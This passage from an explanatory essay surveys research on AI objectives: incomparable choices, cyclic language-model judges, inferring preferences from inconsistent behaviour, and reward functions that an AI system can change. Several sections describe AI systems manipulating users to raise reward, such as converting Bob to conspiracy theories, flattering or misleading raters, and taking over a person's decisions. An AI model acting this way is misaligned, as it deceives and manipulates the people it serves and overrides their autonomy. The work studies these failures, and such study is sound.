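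The model gives every attempt, such as a taxi ride, a separate utility for each objective. With one choice of settings, it predicts that a person will prefer a ride 94 per cent of the time if it is 4 points better than another on both speed and safety. If the ride is 4 points better on speed but 4 worse on safety, the model predicts the answer "incomparable" 98 per cent of the time. If the rides match on both, the most likely answer is "equal".

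Letting people answer that two options are incomparable makes the utilities harder to learn. If someone calls two rides incomparable, the first may be faster and the second safer, or the reverse, and both explanations fit the answer well. An explanation halfway between them makes the rides equal on both objectives, which fits the answer badly. The error therefore has two low points with higher error between them, and a program that reduces the error step by step may settle in the wrong one. Drago and colleagues prove that every model meeting their basic requirements has a problem of this kind when there are two or more objectives.

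Even if a program learns the utilities correctly, it ends up with a set of behaviours, none of which beats another on every objective, so someone still has to choose among them.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) doubts that people could give such answers reliably, because few can tell whether they are facing incomparable options, equal options, or a lack of information. Wang calls a choice "hard" when the options are incomparable. Mara's choice between the bus and the bicycle, which a free coffee didn't settle, is an example.

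Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. A weighted sum of objectives always gives a winner or a tie. The main alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but this doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. In an easy choice between preventing an atrocity and eating a slice of cake, both options would be on the list, because eating the cake does better on the objective of getting cake.

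Wang suggests giving the agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when all the models agree. Suppose route X scores 6 for speed and 4 for safety, and route Y scores the reverse. A model that puts 60 per cent of the weight on speed ranks X higher, by 5.2 to 4.8, and a model that puts 60 per cent on safety ranks Y higher by the same margin. The agent therefore treats the choice as hard. If Y's speed score rises by 0.1, the models still disagree, whereas a single model with equal weights would go from a tie to ranking Y higher.

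This design resembles Wentworth's committee, which makes a change only if no member objects. It might face the same pressure to fill the gaps in its preferences, because a contract between the reward models could increase expected reward according to each of them. With such a contract in place, the agent would stop recognising some of its hard choices.

An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to resolve it. It could refer the choice to a person, but a self-driving car often has no time for that. It could pick at random, which seems fine for choosing a holiday destination but not for decisions about organ transplants. Or it could revise its objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang thinks no known technology allows an AI to do this as people do, because even systems that modify their own rewards follow learning rules that people designed.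 He is also unsure whether we should want this, since an agent that can rewrite its priorities may rewrite them badly.

Wang sets language models aside, arguing that they predict what a decision-maker would say and don't weigh objectives of their own. Leibo and colleagues think that people also decide largely by predicting what someone like them would do. If so, people and language models differ less in this respect than Wang supposes.

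### Judges whose verdicts form cycles

Many developers now use a language model instead of a person to judge which of two answers is better. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a judge often produced cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when it compared enough answers to the same prompt. Asking it about each item on a checklist separately reduced the cycles but didn't eliminate them.

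If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single answer is best, but a system that gives each one a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. With several criteria, there may be no mixture that guarantees winning half the time on each. Suppose A always beats B for clarity, and B always beats A for accuracy. A system that mixes them equally wins only a quarter of its clarity comparisons against an opponent that always answers A, and no other mixture has a better worst case. But a system that knew its opponent's mixture in advance could copy it and win half the time on both criteria.

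An imaginary opponent that can pick both the criterion and the answers may therefore make every system look bad. Zhang and colleagues limit this opponent by penalising it for departing from a reference model. Their "maximum-entropy Blackwell winner", named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the system with the best worst-case result against this restricted opponent. Such a system exists even when the judgements on every criterion form cycles.

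The penalty also simplifies training. The opponent's best strategy is to give the reference model's answers, but with more weight on those that do well against the system. A program can calculate this directly instead of training a second model as the opponent. For each prompt, it then finds the criterion on which the system is weakest and trains the system to improve on that one, so nobody has to set fixed weights for the criteria.

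Zhang and colleagues used the method to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. According to the judge used in training, the new model beat the original about three times in four, and a model trained on a weighted sum of checklist scores about two times in three. With a different judge, its score on a test of general conversation rose from 42.4 to 49.2, while the weighted-sum model scored 42.5. On a test of following instructions, it scored 55.4, but a version trained on one overall judgement scored 55.3, so handling the criteria separately added almost nothing there. The criteria were items on checklists for good answers, so the results don't show how the method would handle a conflict between a task and a rule, where improving the weakest criterion may be the wrong aim.

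### How many objectives at once?

Even the right objectives may be too many for a learner of limited ability to pursue at once. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009), Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated organisations whose members searched for improvements with limited foresight. When the members had many weakly related goals, they could rarely find a change that helped with all of them, and performance stopped improving. The problem was worse when their decisions depended more on one another. Cyert and March's firms avoided it by attending to one goal at a time.

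The simulated organisations did better when members pursued only some of the goals, when different members had different goals, or when members alternated between goals. Specifying only some of the goals could therefore advance the full set better than specifying all of them. A single weighted reward might also prevent the freeze, because gains on one goal could make up for losses on another, but the designer would have to know the weights.

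Leaving a goal out of an AI system's training is riskier than this suggests. The sandbox leaves out conduct, so the policy that does best there breaks every rule that interferes with the task. Training on the goals in turn is safer, but only if the learner retains one goal while it trains on the next. Brennan and colleagues' forgetful learner would lose its good conduct after seven rounds of training on the task alone, so its developer would have to return to conduct training sooner than that or keep replaying the earlier conduct training.

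## What should a system aim at when human preferences are inconsistent and it can change them?

Replaying the conduct training helps only if the people who judge the system keep wanting the same conduct. On Sundays Ines wants to cycle to work the next day, but on Mondays she wants to drive. An assistant planning her travel would have to decide which wish to serve, and its suggestions could change both.

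### Opposite goals, same behaviour

The assistant might begin by watching what Ines does. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the reward someone seems to be pursuing from her behaviour. They usually assume that she pursues it well, apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without that assumption, behaviour alone can't show what she wants.

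One model describes a person by a reward function, which specifies what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. At least four combinations of reward function and planner explain why Ines drives on Monday.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To drive | Picks what she wants most | Drives |
| To cycle | Picks what she wants least | Drives |
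| Nothing in particular | Drives whatever she wants | Drives |
| To cycle | Picks what she wants most, unless comfort tempts her | Drives |

Most people who know Ines would choose the last row. But the second row reverses both the goal and the planner of the first, and the two reversals cancel out. We can do this to any explanation. Doing it to the last row gives an Ines who dislikes cycling and plans so badly that she usually works towards what she dislikes.

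Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the reversed explanation would fit her behavior even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. An assistant that believed this explanation would work against her in everything. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the assistant does, there is some goal that fits all the evidence and by which the assistant's mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

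When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a program that reproduces everything Ines would do needs 10,000 characters. No explanation can be much shorter, because each has to reproduce the same behaviour. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does adds perhaps a line. The sensible explanation has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, it would have to account for an irrelevant number affecting what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. It also can't separate the sensible explanation from its reverse, because the reverse adds only two minus signs to the program.

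Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part about minus signs for any programming language in which changing a sign takes little code. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

Yet every day people work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like. It may also help to know how someone reached a decision. In their example, a poker player holds a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better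 hand. If we could see that she calculated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above a half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know that the quantity she calculated was her chance of winning, which is hard to establish for a brain.

### Building in the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote particular human errors into the program. To put numbers on their main example, suppose Ines goes out for lunch. Doughnuts are worth 5 to her, and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 9. One doughnut shop is four steps away. The café is six steps away, and the road to it passes an identical doughnut shop five steps away. She is impatient, so she divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*.

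At her starting point, the nearest doughnuts are worth 5/5, or 1, and the café is worth 9/7, or about 1.3, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café, one step further, is worth 4.5, so she goes into the shop instead.

Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who simply preferred the café would have walked past. Her route therefore shows the conflict. It also implies that she values the meal at between 7 and 10, since below 7 she would never have set out for the café, and above 10 she would have resisted the doughnuts. If she had foreseen the temptation, she might have taken a seven-step detour, since the café would still be worth 9/8 to her.

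The program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of values, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error best explain the route. Evans and colleagues gave it a record of one person's three lunches. She ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a detour. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, while a program with no model of temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54 per cent said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

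This method gets round Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming what behaviour can't reveal. Evans and colleagues allow for random errors, so choices can range from pure chance to perfect, but they exclude the reversed planner, who reliably picks what she wants least. The only systematic errors they allow for are false beliefs and impatience. They also take the value of each lunch before discounting as what she really wants, so choosing the doughnut counts as a lapse. That assumption is easy to accept for doughnuts, but it would be harder to accept for someone who plans a life of constant work and keeps stopping to see her friends.

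Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that any list of errors depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered so far. They would rather model people as making good use of limited time and computing power, which could explain many errors at once. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, but thought it extremely difficult in practice and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Neither objection makes the method useless where most people would agree on what counts as a lapse. But where people disagree, as they might about the hard worker, observing her more won't settle it.

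### A reward for changing the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an assistant could know exactly what someone wants at every moment and still not know what to aim at, because its actions can change what the person wants.

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state of the world and the system's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version adds a state for the person, written θ, which covers everything that affects how she scores the system's actions, including her tastes, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function. The system's actions help determine the next θ as well as the next state of the world, so they can change the person's reward function.

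In the main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. He scores the two actions as follows.

| | Exposes him | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Recommender systems usually treat clicks as reward, so each action gets the score Bob gives it at the time. If the system always exposes him, it scores -100 in the first round and 100 in every later round.

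| Rounds | Total if it always does nothing | Total if it always exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three rounds onwards, the system earns more by changing Bob's tastes, even if nobody rewards it for manipulation. A developer who assumed his tastes were fixed would see the total rise and might think the system had discovered what he liked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if we only check whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied, we can't tell a system that respects them from one that has shaped what they want.

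Ten rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 by Bob's present scores and 1,000 by his later ones. Judging the change by both his old and his new utility, as Cohen and Axelrod did with their factory manager, therefore can't show whether it is an improvement.

If the present Bob could protect himself by scoring the first exposure far below −100, the later Bob could respond with more extreme scores of his own, and neither would have a reason to stop. This weakens any defense of the total of 800 that says Bob would have given a much lower score if he really minded.

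Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the scores can give both answers. We could try to add the information that distinguishes them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could get all of it from people in practice.

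### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging the system. The standards differ in whose scores they count. The paper applies them to Bob's case and to Derek's, which is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He will write only if the system pushes him, and once he becomes a poet, he hates being one.

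| Standard | Whose scores count | With Bob, the system | With Derek, the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
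| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unanimous | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Three of these standards count the person's present scores. Under real-time scoring, the system converts Bob. Making the system look only one step ahead prevents this, because converting him doesn't raise the score immediately, but it leads to other kinds of influence. A news feed that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, which gets a click now but later loses the reader's trust. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube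 explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes converting Bob worthwhile. Under the constrained standard, the system may not alter how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. In most of the examples, this means the system can only do nothing.

Counting later scores is worse, because the system can change the person who gives them. Even if there is only one round, it gains by converting Bob, since the new Bob gives it 100 and the old Bob would have given it 10. It pushes Derek into poetry and stops just before the end, so that he is ambitious again in time to approve of the whole record. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can get a higher rating by flattering or misleading the reader.

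Under the initial standard, the system has no direct reason to change the person, but it may keep him from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and bring him back if he drifts away. Asking him for his preferences again every month may not help, because he will ask to stay as he is. The initial standard also doesn't protect Derek, who would score his life as a poet at −10 a step while he was living it.

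The natural-shifts standard at least lets people change their minds, but only in ways they would have anyway, which makes it a poor standard for a tutor or a therapist. A designer who privileges one version of the person can get both Bob and Diana right by choosing a different version for each, but she has to know which to choose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* also finds fixed targets of this kind in current practice, both in general sets of values and in assistants that adapt to each user's current preferences.

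Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is the unanimous standard, under which the system may act only if every version of the person scores the result at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also prevents the system from getting Diana off the sofa.

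Unanimity can even permit a doubtful change. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie scores this outcome at least as high as leaving him alone, so the system may do it. Yet Charlie scored his life at −1 before the change, and now that he worries about his water, he scores it at −5.

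These cases are invented, so they show that each standard can fail, but not how often. Several of the standards also need a baseline of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something. But the standards fail even though Carroll and colleagues give the system complete knowledge of the person's scores and how they change, so better methods of inference wouldn't remove the problem.

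### Which version of the person should decide?

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a user tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

Which preferences the assistant should follow may depend on why hers changed. *Strategic Attribute Learning (2024)*, an economics paper, suggests that the earlier preferences are the better standard if a person has given in to temptation, and the later ones if their circumstances have changed, such as through illness or parenthood. By this rule, the assistant should refuse to order the food if she has a craving, but order it if a doctor has since told her to gain weight. The rule needs an addition for changes that the assistant caused. For example, the assistant may have learned to soothe her worries about health because users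 who don't worry are easier to satisfy.

Many philosophers would ask what she would want on reflection. Richard Brandt described the ideal judge as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for AI, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This gives the assistant a reason to discount a craving and a way to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana might well ask for the nudges when she is calm, but Bob would probably not ask for conversion.

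But nobody can reach the ideal state and report back. People also reflect differently depending on how they start. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their values. They also cite an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds. An assistant that helped the user reflect could therefore affect what she ended up endorsing.

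An assistant that was sure of the answer could be more dangerous still. If it concluded that Ines, on reflection, wants to be healthy, its best action by that standard would be to lock away her car keys. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises the goals of an imperfectly rational person gains by taking over her decisions, if it can make her choose perfectly. Even if she is perfectly rational, a system that is slightly unsure of her goal can gain by changing what she pursues. Suppose the system is 99 per cent sure of her goal, and leaving her alone is worth 10 by that goal. It could instead make her pursue something very easy, which would be worth 1,000 if that were her true goal and 5 if it weren't. On average that is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15, which is more than 10, so the system changes her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model leaves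 out self-determination.

The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2004 that we should judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people, not by how well it satisfies their preferences. This standard doesn't require people to have consistent preferences. Tom's cyclic preferences leave him with no best way to travel, but he still has more opportunity with three vehicles than with two. On this view, the assistant should order the fast food, because the user wants it now and the choice is hers.

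Christian Schubert objected in 2015 that Sugden's ideal person responds to uncertainty about what she will want later by rejecting every limit on herself. Many people want some limits. Hammond's potential addict would pay a friend to stop him, and the user who asked the assistant to refuse her was asking for fewer options. If the assistant gives in at once, it takes away her opportunity to bind herself.

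A system can also change people without removing any of their options, as with Bob, who could still watch anything he liked after his conversion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* therefore requires more than a wide range of options. People should understand the relevant consequences, be able to refuse or leave, be able to revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. These conditions would count against Bob's conversion if it left him less able to change his mind again. They don't settle the user's case, because her freedom to revise her aims conflicts with her wish to bind herself. The assistant might reduce the conflict by asking her, when she makes the rule, how long it should last and what would be a good reason to end it early.

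Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind much of this discussion, that an AI system should aim to satisfy somebody's preferences. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score leaves out much of both, particularly when the values have no common measure. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. For broader jobs, they think a system should follow the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

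A system's role gives its designer a basis for treating Bob and Diana differently, which their scores did not provide. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging tired people to exercise, at least if they signed up for it, but a news service's job does not include converting its audience to conspiracy theories. The designer therefore doesn't first have to find out which version of Bob or Diana is the real one. This seems the most promising of the answers for systems with a well-defined job.

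The norm helps less when the job is vague. A good general assistant should respect the user's wishes and care about her health, but the norm doesn't rank these when they conflict. Developers would also have to train the system on somebody's judgement of whether it behaved like a good assistant. If users judged this after talking to the system, it could again gain by influencing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

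Norms change too, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out, so a standard that people agree on today may not suit them in ten years. If they rely on assistants during those years, the assistants may shape what they expect of a good one. Developers could check for this by comparing users' views with those of people who have used assistants very little, but such people may be hard to find by then and may differ from users in other ways.
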